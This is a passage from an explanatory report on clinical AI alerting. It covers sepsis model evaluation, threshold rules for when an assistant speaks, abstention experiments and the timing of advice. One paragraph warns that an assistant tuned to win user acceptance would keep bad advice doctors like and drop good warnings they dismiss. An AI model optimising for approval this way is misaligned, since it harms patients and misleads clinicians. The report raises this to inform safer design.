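| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and any sepsis-related order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The sensitivities in the first and last rows nearly match those in the hypothetical hospital. Before doctors had acted, the model flagged one in five sepsis cases and ranked patients no better than chance.

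News accounts give different figures. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* gives 53 per cent as the lowest result, but this is the AUROC for predictions made before a blood culture, regardless of other orders. A 2026 commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that the model identified high-risk patients "in 87% of cases". That figure is the AUROC, not the share of cases identified. The model flagged 79 per cent of sepsis cases even when all its predictions were counted.

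Leakage probably explains only part of the fall. Predicting earlier is harder, and the records held a median of 22 orders at the time of the first sepsis-related order, compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but less than the Epic model's, which fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

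The method may also have made the model look worse than it was. The researchers judged each stay by its highest score before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of five hours after admission, but the others stayed for a median of 86 hours, so they had many more chances to receive a high score.

The last cut-off is also strict, because it excludes alerts that come after the first sepsis-related order. In 47 per cent of cases that order was a lactate test, and an alert after the test could still lead to earlier antibiotics. But even when the researchers counted all predictions up to the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was only 0.55.

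Studies disagree on whether the alerts sped up treatment. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a study in which patients whose doctors received the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in time to antibiotics. An alert that adds no information may still help as a reminder, a benefit that an accuracy test cannot detect.

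### The second version

Both evaluations tested the original version of Epic's sepsis model. Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can tune on their own records, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original in August 2025, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

In a test on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, the second version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions before sepsis onset, and from 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order. So unlike the first version, this one often identified patients before their doctors had visibly acted.

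False alarms remained common. At thresholds that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 74 to 87 per cent of flagged patients did not develop sepsis. The 60 per cent also omits some early cases. The second version gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no count. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42 of every 100 cases there (0.6 × 70).

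Leakage can also enter through the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3, a common research definition that combines organ damage with suspected infection. Their records showed suspected infection only if a doctor had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody recognised, who most needed the alert, would therefore not count as cases.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) repeated Kamran and colleagues' test on the second version and has the same difficulty. Under Sepsis-3, counting only predictions made before cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUROC of 0.89. But the study defined onset as the time of the culture or antibiotics, so this cut-off could remove few predictions. Counting only predictions made before the first lactate order was a tougher test, and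 the AUROC fell to 0.75. That is still well above chance, and another measure, which gives more weight to the accuracy of alerts, improved.

The results also depend on whether the evaluator counts patients or predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version both ways on 31,951 hospital stays. For the patient-level evaluation, they used each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. For the prediction-level evaluation, they checked each hour whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. The AUROC dropped to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

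Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, the AUROC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm could mute a later, well-timed alert. These hospitals used the general version of the model, and tuning might improve the results. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for tuned versions when they scored each prediction against the following 12 hours.

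Better predictions do not necessarily lead to better care. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) examined whether patients' outcomes changed after one healthcare system began showing clinicians the Epic model's output. The study compared 86,884 inpatient visits from before the change with 14,254 from the four months after it, and used models trained on the earlier visits to estimate what would have happened without the alerts. In the later period, inpatient mortality was 1.21 per cent, compared with an expected 1.82 per cent, and 43.5 per cent of patients received antibiotics, compared with an expected 47.0 per cent.

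These results are encouraging, particularly because overtreatment prompted by the alerts would have raised antibiotic use. But the fall in deaths is too large to credit to the alerts alone. Mortality among all inpatients was a third lower than expected, and sepsis contributes to only about a third of hospital deaths, so the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all deaths involving sepsis. The comparison also included no hospital without the alerts over the same months, so any other improvement in care after the launch would look like an effect of the model.

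### Aiming at the wrong time

A model that predicts the onset of sepsis perfectly may still give its advice too late, because treatment may need to begin before formal onset. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centres about eight real cases of sepsis. On average, the clinicians recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8).

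If a patient meets the definition at 14:00, clinicians would on average want antibiotics to start at 07:00. An alert at 10:00 has a lead time of four hours by the usual measure, but it comes three hours after clinicians would want treatment to start. At two of the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues, the median lead time before onset was 1.9 and 4.2 hours. If the seven-hour gap applied at those two systems, more than half of their correct alerts would have come after clinicians wanted treatment to start.

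Eight cases is a small sample, and clinicians who read a written case may suspect sepsis sooner than they would on a busy ward. Earlier treatment is also not always better. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, a study of 34,087 patients, classed about 40 per cent of them as having possible sepsis. Very few of these patients went on to develop it, and the timing of antibiotics made little difference to their outcomes. For such patients, an earlier alert might lead to unnecessary antibiotics without preventing harm.

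The choice of sepsis definition also changes the measured lead time. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions to the same model and found median lead times of 1.4, 3.4 and 4.5 hours, so a supplier could quote the longest without changing the model.

### Faster confirmation and lower mortality

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, is often presented as a success in contrast to Epic's first model. Developers at Johns Hopkins built it with help from nurses and intensive care doctors, and left antibiotics out of its inputs, which removes one source of leakage. When an alert appears, a doctor or nurse can open it and confirm or reject the suspicion of sepsis.

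A study of TREWS, a sepsis alert system, included 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. According to the review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026), mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences between patients (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). This is a relative reduction of 18.7 per cent. Scientific American reported that the results suggest TREWS "led to earlier sepsis diagnosis and reduced mortality".

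The study could not establish this, because it compared fast responses to an alert with slow ones and had no group without alerts. Patients whose alerts doctors confirm quickly may differ from the rest in ways that affect survival. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients have sepsis and confirming the alert has no effect on anyone's survival. Half are clear cases, and 10 per cent of them die. The other half are unclear because other illnesses mask the sepsis, and 20 per cent of them die. Doctors quickly confirm 80 per cent of the clear cases and 40 per cent of the unclear ones.

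| | Confirmed within three hours | Confirmed later or never |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 400 patients, 40 deaths | 100 patients, 10 deaths |
| Unclear cases | 200 patients, 40 deaths | 300 patients, 60 deaths |
| All cases | 600 patients, 80 deaths (13.3%) | 400 patients, 70 deaths (17.5%) |

Mortality is 4.2 percentage points lower with quick confirmation, even though confirmation prevented no deaths. Adjusting for how clear each case was would remove the difference, but hospital records may not include everything a doctor sees at the bedside.

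The bias could also run in the opposite direction. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) suggests that staff may respond faster when patients are more obviously ill and when shifts are better staffed. Sicker patients die more often, which would hide a benefit of the alert, while better staffing would exaggerate one. The review rated the study at serious risk of bias for this reason. TREWS may well save lives, but showing this would take a trial that assigns the alerts at random.

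### A test to run before launch

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by setting the window in which an alert would be useful before looking at the model's results. Doctors and nurses who will use the assistant go through past cases hour by hour, without seeing what happened next, and mark when they would first want an alert and when they would start treatment. Their answers will differ, so the evaluator should report the spread as well as the median. The window closes early enough to leave time to respond, and no later than when staff acted in the real case.

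The evaluator then counts only alerts that fall inside the window. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 50 past cases of sepsis. The first alert comes too early in five cases, inside the window in 18 and too late in 17, and ten cases have no alert. Ordinary sensitivity is 80 per cent (40 of 50), but useful sensitivity is 36 per cent (18 of 50). If the hospital plans to mute repeated alerts, the test must mute them too. Otherwise, the test could count one of the five early cases as a success because of a second alert that staff would never see.

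Evaluations should report false alarms in a unit that staff can picture, such as the number per shift. At two of the health systems studied by Wong and colleagues, when no sepsis followed within 12 hours, 96 per cent of the second Epic version's scores were below the alert threshold. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, so a nurse with six patients would receive 192 scores in an eight-hour shift. If none of the patients developed sepsis, about eight of these would be false alarms (192 × 0.04). On a ward of 24 patients, there would be about 31 per shift. Muting would reduce these numbers, especially if a few patients caused most of the alarms.

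The last stage is silent running, in which the model scores current patients but nobody involved in their care sees the output. Past records may include results that staff entered or corrected hours later, whereas a silent run uses only what is available at the time. It also keeps the alerts from changing the outcomes used to judge them. A visible alert might prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which helps the patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition and makes the alert look correct. Or it might lead to treatment that prevents sepsis, which makes a useful alert look false.

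Dutta and colleagues ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently for five and a half months at nine hospitals, covering 198,494 patient visits. They checked their automated definitions of sepsis against 35 randomly chosen patient records and found no decline in the model's weekly accuracy. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82 per cent of Sepsis-3 cases before onset, but staff would have had to assess about nine flagged patients to find each case. The hospitals learned this before any nurse had answered an alert, but a silent run cannot show how staff would respond to alerts or whether patients would benefit.

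The rarer the condition, the longer a silent run has to last. To estimate useful sensitivity to within ten percentage points, an evaluator needs about 96 cases (1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.1²). If 3 per cent of patients develop sepsis, that takes about 3,200 admissions, or 32 weeks at a hospital that admits 100 patients a week.

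## Deciding when the assistant should speak and when it should stay silent

A silent run measures how often an assistant would be right at a given threshold, but it isn't enough to choose the threshold, because that choice depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm.

### The cost rule

Suppose an assistant estimates the probability *p* that a patient needs an intervention. Let C_FA be the loss from a false alarm and C_FN the loss from a miss (a "false negative"), both measured in the same unit. Correct warnings and correct silence have zero loss.

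If the assistant intervenes, it does harm only when there was no need, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FA. If it stays silent, it does harm only when there was a need, so the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. It should intervene when silence would cost at least as much as speaking:

*p* × C_FN ≥ (1 − *p*) × C_FA

Collecting the terms in *p* gives the threshold:

*p* ≥ C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_FN)

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the assistant should speak when the probability of a real problem is above 50 per cent. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 21, or about 5 per cent. The assistant is then right to give an alert that only just passes the threshold, even though about 95 in 100 such alerts will be false.

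Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, trace this way of weighing benefits against harms to Horvitz's 1999 work in computing. It has two demanding requirements. Someone has to put a number on each harm, even though nurses bear most of the false alarms and patients bear the misses. The probabilities must also be calibrated, so that about five in 100 of the patients given a 5 per cent chance of needing help do need it.

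### Adding the chance that the user accepts

The basic rule assumes that users act on every warning they need. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a method presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), allows for users who decline help. It uses the probability that the user needs help, p_need, and the probability that the user would accept help if offered, p_accept. C_FA is now the cost of an offer that the user refuses, and C_FN is the cost of silence when the user needed help and would have accepted it.

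Speaking has an expected cost of (1 − p_accept) × C_FA, and silence has an expected cost of p_accept × p_need × C_FN. Comparing the two as before gives the PRISM rule, under which the assistant intervenes only if

p_accept ≥ C_FA ÷ (C_FA + p_need × C_FN)

The table applies the rule to two hypothetical assistants. One warns of falling blood pressure in intensive care, where a miss is 20 times as bad as an unwanted interruption. The other suggests wording for discharge letters, where a miss is only twice as bad.

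| | Threshold when p_need is 0.3 | Threshold when p_need is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure warning (C_FA = 1, C_FN = 20) | 1 ÷ 7 = 0.14 | 1 ÷ 19 = 0.05 |
| Letter wording (C_FA = 1, C_FN = 2) | 1 ÷ 1.6 = 0.63 | 1 ÷ 2.8 = 0.36 |

If the user has a 40 per cent chance of accepting, the blood pressure assistant should speak in both cases, but the letter assistant should speak only when the need is high.

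Anyone who builds from the paper should check the threshold formula, because the version in the appendix differs from the one in the main text. The appendix gives the code's default threshold as (p_need × C_FN) ÷ (C_FA + p_need × C_FN), and according to the appendix, all the reported results use this version. This threshold rises with need. In intensive care it would be 0.86 at a p_need of 0.3 and 0.95 at 0.9, so the assistant would speak less often as the patient's need grew. The derivation supports the rule in the main text, but the discrepancy makes it uncertain how well the paper's experiments test that rule.

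Those experiments used recorded events from coding, writing and daily life. A panel of three language models judged whether each user needed help and would have accepted it. The panel agreed with human volunteers on 89 per cent of a sample. About 23 per cent of the PRISM model's offers were false alarms, compared with 50 per cent for an earlier system built for the same task, and it still offered help on 99 per cent of the occasions that called for it. When the researchers made the model decide using only the chance of acceptance, false alarms rose to 62.5 per cent. They explain that users often accept suggestions that are helpful but badly timed.

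For an untrained model with poorly calibrated probabilities, a fixed threshold of 0.5 worked better than one that varied with need. It caught 92 per cent of the occasions for help instead of 72 per cent, with slightly fewer false alarms. A team that cannot check its model's calibration may therefore do better with a fixed threshold. Fu and colleagues also had the model reason for longer when a case fell close to the threshold. This affected about 11 per cent of cases and added about 20 milliseconds to the slowest responses, but it cut false alarms from 29 to 21 per cent.

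### Accepted advice can be wrong

In the PRISM derivation, accepted advice carries no penalty, even if it is wrong, and a correct warning that the user dismisses counts as a false alarm. Neither assumption is safe in a hospital. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, clinicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

An assistant might suggest new drug doses for 100 patients, all of whom need a change. Doctors accept 90 of the suggestions, of which 80 are right and 10 are overdoses. Each right dose prevents 5 units of harm, each overdose causes 50, and each refused suggestion causes 1. The PRISM threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or 0.17, and the acceptance rate of 0.90 easily passes it. Yet the assistant prevents 400 units of harm (80 × 5) and causes 510 (10 × 50 + 10 × 1), so the patients would have been better off if it had stayed silent.

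An assistant tuned to win acceptance would, over time, keep the bad advice that doctors like and drop the good warnings they tend to dismiss. A safer design separately estimates whether the advice is correct, using patients' outcomes or expert review, and adds a penalty for wrong advice that the user follows. Some warnings should also bypass the calculation that decides whether the assistant speaks. Fu and colleagues note that systems like theirs need hard safety constraints so that the rule for when to speak cannot suppress critical security warnings.

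### When the condition is rare

The rarer a condition is, the more false alarms a given threshold produces for each correct alert. If 20 of 1,000 patients are ill, a system with a sensitivity of 80 per cent finds 16 of them. If its specificity is 90 per cent, it correctly stays silent for 882 of the 980 patients who are well. It raises false alarms for the other 98, so only 16 of its 114 alerts are correct.

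A stricter threshold might lower the sensitivity to 60 per cent and raise the specificity to 99 per cent.

| | Lower threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 16 | 12 |
| Ill patients missed | 4 | 8 |
| False alarms | 98 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 14% | 55% |

The stricter threshold produces 88 fewer false alarms but misses four more ill patients, which is 22 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. It is therefore better only if a miss is less than 22 times as bad as a false alarm.

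The cost rule gives the same answer if the designer applies it to the right patients. The choice between the thresholds affects only the 92 patients whom the lower one flags and the stricter one does not. Four of them (4.3 per cent) are ill, so under the rule these alerts are worth giving if a miss is at least 22 times as bad as a false alarm. Applying the rule to the average of all 114 alerts from the more sensitive system would be misleading. If a miss were 15 times as bad, for example, an alert would need at least a 6 per cent chance of being correct. The average alert, at 14 per cent, would exceed that, but the extra 92 alerts would not be worth giving.

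The comparison so far assumes that staff respond to every alert, but frequent false alarms make them less likely to respond. If nurses act on 90 per cent of the stricter system's alerts and only 60 per cent of the more sensitive system's, they reach about 11 ill patients with the stricter system (12 × 0.9) and about ten with the more sensitive one (16 × 0.6). The more sensitive system helps fewer patients whenever its response rate is less than three-quarters of the stricter system's.

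### Waiting for more data

An assistant can also put off the decision until it knows more. Waiting is worthwhile only while the expected gain in accuracy outweighs the harm of the delay:

expected cost of the best decision now − expected cost of the best decision with the new data > expected harm of the delay

Suppose a patient has a 30 per cent chance of internal bleeding. A missed bleed does 20 units of harm, and a false alarm does 4 because it pulls a surgeon away from someone else. Warning now has an expected harm of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, and staying silent has an expected harm of 0.3 × 20 = 6, so the best immediate decision is to warn. But a test result is due in half an hour. The test detects 90 per cent of bleeds and clears 90 per cent of patients who are not bleeding.

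If the assistant waits and then follows the test, it gives a false alarm 7 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.1) and misses a bleed 3 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.1). The expected harm is 0.07 × 4 + 0.03 × 20 = 0.88, which is 1.92 less than that of warning now. But the delay harms the 27 per cent of such patients who are bleeding and will test positive, so waiting is better only if half an hour's delay does each of them less than 1.92 ÷ 0.27, or about 7, units of harm. The delay might do 2 units of harm with a slow bleed, so the assistant should wait, but 10 with a fast one, so it should warn at once. If the result would arrive too late for treatment, the delay would do the full 20 units of harm of a missed bleed.

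New data has no value if it cannot change the decision. If the patient's chance of bleeding were 90 per cent, it would still be 50 per cent after a negative test. That is well above the threshold of 17 per cent (4 ÷ 24), so the assistant would warn whatever the result, and waiting for the test would only delay the warning.

The harm from a missed intervention or an interruption also changes over time. Fu and colleagues treat both harms as constant, but acknowledge that a missed intervention does more harm as a deadline approaches and that an interruption does less when the user is visibly stuck. A threshold for speaking that suits the start of the window may be too high near its end.

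Sometimes the user already knows the information the assistant lacks. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) argues that tests of clinical language models should distinguish asking for more information from handing the decision back, because the usual tests, which only let a model answer or abstain, hide the difference. A nurse can answer a question about a patient's last meal in seconds, but if the model defers instead, the nurse has to work out what information it lacked.

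Language models do not reliably abstain when they have too little information. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested models on psychiatric cases with instructions that allowed them to abstain. Most still gave a diagnosis in more than 60 per cent of the cases that experts considered to have too little information, and Gemma-3-27B did so in more than 90 per cent. Mistral-3.1-24B made this error less often but abstained on nearly 60 per cent of the cases that did have enough information. Both are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. Still, permission to abstain mostly replaced one error with the other, so a designer should not assume that an instruction can replace a tested threshold.

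### Short messages and informative ones

Delivering a message also uses up some of the time available to react. Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues studied this problem for spoken warnings in *Timing the Message*, presented at the 2026 conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS). They assume that each word takes about 0.3 seconds, so "Slow down!" takes 0.6 seconds and their longer example, "Ease off the gas, there's a car entering from your right", takes about 3.3. At 108 kilometres per hour, a car travels 18 metres during the first message and 99 during the second. The short message leaves more time to react, but it does not tell the driver why to slow down or by how much, and an overreaction could cause a rear-end collision.

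The researchers trained an assistant by trial and error to choose when to speak, what to speak about and how much to say. They tested it in simulations that included landing a spacecraft and driving past merging traffic. One version ignored delays. A second allowed for the time it takes to deliver a message, and a third also allowed for the user's reaction time.

| Delays taken into account | Success in piloting | Success in driving |
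|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 28% |
| Delivery of the message | 94% | 87% |
| Delivery and the user's reaction | 97% | 93% |

Most of the improvement came from accounting for the time it takes to deliver a message. Accounting for reaction time as well brought a further gain, but it was not statistically significant. In a harder version of the piloting task, the third version gave short alerts to prevent an immediate crash, switched to longer messages once the craft had slowed, and stopped speaking when the danger had passed. A message can also be both quick to act on and informative if it puts the action first. A user who hears "slow down" can start to brake while the rest of the sentence gives the reason.

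All the users in these experiments were simulated. A language model estimated how much of each message a person would understand after each word, and the researchers did not check those estimates against real people. The assistant worked well when the simulated pilot took up to two time steps (about 0.6 seconds) to react, but at three steps success fell to 11 per cent, even when the researchers had trained the assistant for that delay. Tired or distracted people often take longer than that, so the assistant would have to speak earlier, on weaker evidence, or take some action itself.

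### Learning when advice helps

The cost rule uses the state of the patient or the road to estimate whether help is needed. Users often already have the right answer, and then even correct advice adds nothing. Noti and Chen (2023), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, trained a program to recognise those cases. Participants estimated the risk that a criminal defendant would break the conditions of pretrial release. For each defendant, the program used the defendant's description, an algorithm's risk estimate and the participant's own first estimate. It showed the algorithm's estimate only if it predicted that this estimate would be more accurate than the participant's.

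The researchers tested this learned policy with 1,096 online workers, each of whom judged 50 defendants. The policy gave advice in 37 per cent of cases. Its choice to speak or stay silent was right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for constant advice, 53 per cent for no advice and 58 per cent for advice at random moments. The workers' final predictions were also better with the learned policy, averaging 0.781 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.770 with constant advice and 0.719 with none. A policy with perfect knowledge of when to advise would have raised their average to 0.825.

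But the learned policy also produced more misses. Workers who used it rated 51 per cent of the defendants who went on to break their conditions as low-risk, compared with 42 per cent under constant advice. They wrongly rated 23 per cent of the other defendants as high-risk, compared with 38 per cent under constant advice. About 326 of every 1,000 defendants in the study's data broke their conditions, so the learned policy would add about 31 misses per 1,000 defendants and remove about 102 false alarms. Constant advice would be better if a miss were more than about three times as bad as a false alarm, as it usually is in medicine. Noti and Chen trained the program only to predict which estimate would be closer to the truth, without accounting for which error did more harm. A hospital could instead train such a policy on the harm caused by each type of error.

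Among workers who received advice at random moments, those who happened to receive less of it followed it more closely, a modest correlation (−0.23) that Noti and Chen call the "scarcity effect". Workers adopted the algorithm's exact estimate in about 70 per cent of cases under the selective policies and 31 per cent under constant advice, but the experiment cannot show how much of that gap was due to scarcity.

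Advice can also reduce the effort people put into their own judgement. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight overall, but tried less hard when the AI was confident. A policy based only on whether the advice is more accurate than the user would not account for this loss of effort.

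The bail experiment used lay workers, not judges. The learned policy also needed the user's own estimate to determine whether the assistant should speak, and a pilot or an emergency doctor may not have time to give one.

### The risk that users switch the assistant off

An unnecessary interruption can distract the user and even lead them to switch the assistant off. Steyvers and Mayer built a planning method that accounts for this risk. The assistant cannot observe how engaged the user is, so it infers this from the user's decisions, then looks several steps ahead to choose whether to advise. In their model, each piece of redundant advice reduces the user's engagement by 30 per cent, while advice that corrects a mistake increases it.

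The effect builds up quickly. After five redundant messages in a row, a user who was fully engaged at the start has a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) of following the next one. If that message concerns an unfamiliar problem, which the user would solve unaided only 30 per cent of the time, the chance of a correct decision is about 42 per cent. Because the model assumes that the advice is always right, the chance would have been 100 per cent if the assistant had stayed silent until then.

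In a simulation by Steyvers and Mayer that alternated between familiar and unfamiliar problems, users made correct decisions 91 per cent of the time when the assistant planned ahead, 85 per cent when it always advised and 77 per cent when it never did. The advantage of planning over constant advice was smaller in a broader set of simulations, at 87 per cent compared with 84. It disappeared when users got familiar problems right only 80 per cent of the time, because they then needed help with those too. The study tested no real users, and an assistant that makes mistakes could lose their engagement for other reasons.

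In a later study, *A Cognitive Framework for Strategic AI Communication*, Mayer and Steyvers (2025) examined how real people use the off switch. The 198 participants watched moving grids and judged which column produced the most black squares. Some received pop-up advice that was right 80 per cent of the time and that they could switch off and on again. The advice appeared on all 40 trials, on a random half or on the hardest half. Some of the other participants could ask for help, and the rest had none.

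People were more likely to switch the advice off after frequent recent pop-ups, and more likely to switch it back on when the task was hard. In *Please Don't Turn Me Off*, an abstract that appears to describe the same experiment, Mayer (2026) reports that people were slow to switch the advice back on even when it would clearly have helped. The groups with AI also gave fewer correct answers per minute than the group without it, partly because the researchers made the assistant annoying on purpose and each pop-up delayed the participant by six seconds.

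False alarms can lead users to switch the system off, and a designer can account for this risk by adding it to the harm of a false alarm. Suppose a needless alert does 1 unit of harm in lost time and has a 2 per cent chance of making a nurse switch the system off, which would lose future help worth 250 units. The expected harm is 1 + 0.02 × 250 = 6 units. If a miss does 20 units of harm, the probability of a real problem needed to justify an alert rises from 5 per cent (1 ÷ 21) to 23 per cent (6 ÷ 26).

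Raising the warning threshold puts some of today's patients at greater risk in order to keep the system in use for later ones. A patient with a 15 per cent chance of a dangerous bleed, for example, would no longer trigger a warning. For the most serious conditions, a hospital may prefer to keep the low threshold and reduce the number of minor alerts instead.

### Telling users that there is no advice

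Users notice when an assistant that usually comments on every case stays silent on one, and this can affect how they treat its later advice.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) reported an experiment on this effect in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. They analysed the decisions of 455 people recruited online, who worked through eight personal finance problems, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each problem had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice.

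One group received advice on every problem. The researchers told the other group that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help. For two problems between the third and the sixth, this group saw the message "No advice available". Both groups received advice on the last two problems, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option. They counted the 115 people with the highest self-rated financial skill as experts.

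| | Advice on every problem | Selective advice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted |
| Other participants | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted |

Selective advice raised acceptance by 15 percentage points among people who saw themselves as experts and tended to lower it among the rest. The two groups' responses differed significantly, but the five-point fall among the non-experts was not statistically significant by itself. With both groups combined in the study's proportions, about 64 per cent accepted the advice under either policy. A hospital that looked only at the average in a pilot study would conclude that selective advice made no difference.

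Selective advice seems to have kept experts from becoming less willing to accept advice, rather than making them more willing. When their first answer was wrong, experts who received advice every time accepted it in 57 per cent of cases early on and 41 per cent later, compared with 61 and 67 per cent for those who received selective advice. These comparisons rest on only 182 responses. Experts with selective advice also reported less mental effort, at 2.1 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6, while the others reported no change. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to this reduction in effort, but estimate that it accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points.

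The experiment is weak evidence about what would happen with a clinical assistant. The participants made financial decisions for about 15 minutes, and the "experts" were people who were confident in their own skill, who may not resemble consultants or airline captains. The researchers withheld advice at random, whereas a real assistant would abstain on the cases that were hardest for it. Its users might learn to read silence as a sign of difficulty, or might find that they got no advice when they most needed it.

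Participants also received no feedback, so they could not learn whether the AI deserved their trust. All its advice was correct, so accepting more of it could do no harm. With an assistant that is sometimes wrong, the same increase could lead experts to accept more bad advice. The comparison group's experience also differed slightly from ordinary constant advice. In place of the two abstentions, the AI advised its members to choose the other good option, even if they had already chosen well. The researchers found no sign that these disagreements explained the experts' falling acceptance.

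An experiment with clinicians found that abstention can itself cause harm. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat fictionalised versions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. An AI assistant gave a separate prediction for each condition. It showed one group all its predictions. For the other group, it withheld the wrong ones and displayed a message that "the model defers to you". The results below cover the conditions for which the researchers had marked the AI's predictions as potentially harmful.

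| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its usual level. But clinicians still failed to give 42 per cent of the needed treatments, about as many as when they saw the wrong predictions and significantly more than when they had no AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, or may have focused on the conditions for which the AI showed a prediction. Every clinician in this group had first confirmed in writing that the AI might still suspect a condition on which it gave no opinion.

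These results came from an unrealistically good abstention system. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so the system hid every wrong prediction and few correct ones. A real system would let some errors through. Clinicians who had used decision support before failed to give only 2 percentage points more of the needed treatments than they did without AI, while clinicians new to it failed to give 13 points more. Experience or training may reduce the problem, although the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians.

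Developers usually estimate the benefit of abstention by assuming that users will decide as they would have without the assistant. Under that assumption, these clinicians would have failed to give 31 of every 100 needed treatments, but they actually failed to give 42. The cost of silence in the cost rule should therefore come from tests with users who have seen the abstention message, and a hospital should test different wordings before relying on one.

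## Choosing the point in the user's work at which advice appears

Even when advice is warranted, the assistant's designer still has to choose when in the user's work to show it. Doctors may adopt a suggestion without much thought if they see it before forming a view, and may ignore it if they have already decided.

### Five possible placements

Suppose a radiologist uses an AI that detects fractures to help examine a wrist X-ray. If the advice appears before the radiologist has assessed the image, the AI marks a suspected fracture as soon as the image opens. The mark draws attention to something the radiologist might have missed. But it can also act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust their judgement too little. The radiologist may accept a false mark, or look less carefully at an image with no marks.

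Advice can anchor users even when it is only a list of possibilities. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians who saw an AI's "options to consider" chose one of the listed plans 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with 15.6 per cent for clinicians without the AI. When the listed plans were poor, seeing them still raised the rate from 1.8 to 17.8 per cent.

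When the advice appears after the radiologist's own reading, the radiologist records a finding before seeing the AI's. This gives two independent readings, and a difference between them can expose a mistake in either. The radiologist may not reconsider, however. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that people find it hard to reverse their decisions, and notes that reopening a finished case takes extra mental effort.

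If the AI shows advice only when its finding differs from the radiologist's, it interrupts the radiologist less often. But it shows nothing when both have made the same mistake, and a radiologist who knows the rule may take the lack of advice as confirmation.

If advice appears only on request, the radiologist chooses when to see it, so it never interrupts. But it helps only radiologists who realise they need it, and one who is confident but wrong won't ask.

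The AI could also wait for a natural break, such as when the radiologist saves a report. This avoids disrupting the radiologist's concentration, but the break may come too late for the advice to be useful.

### Advice in a trauma emergency

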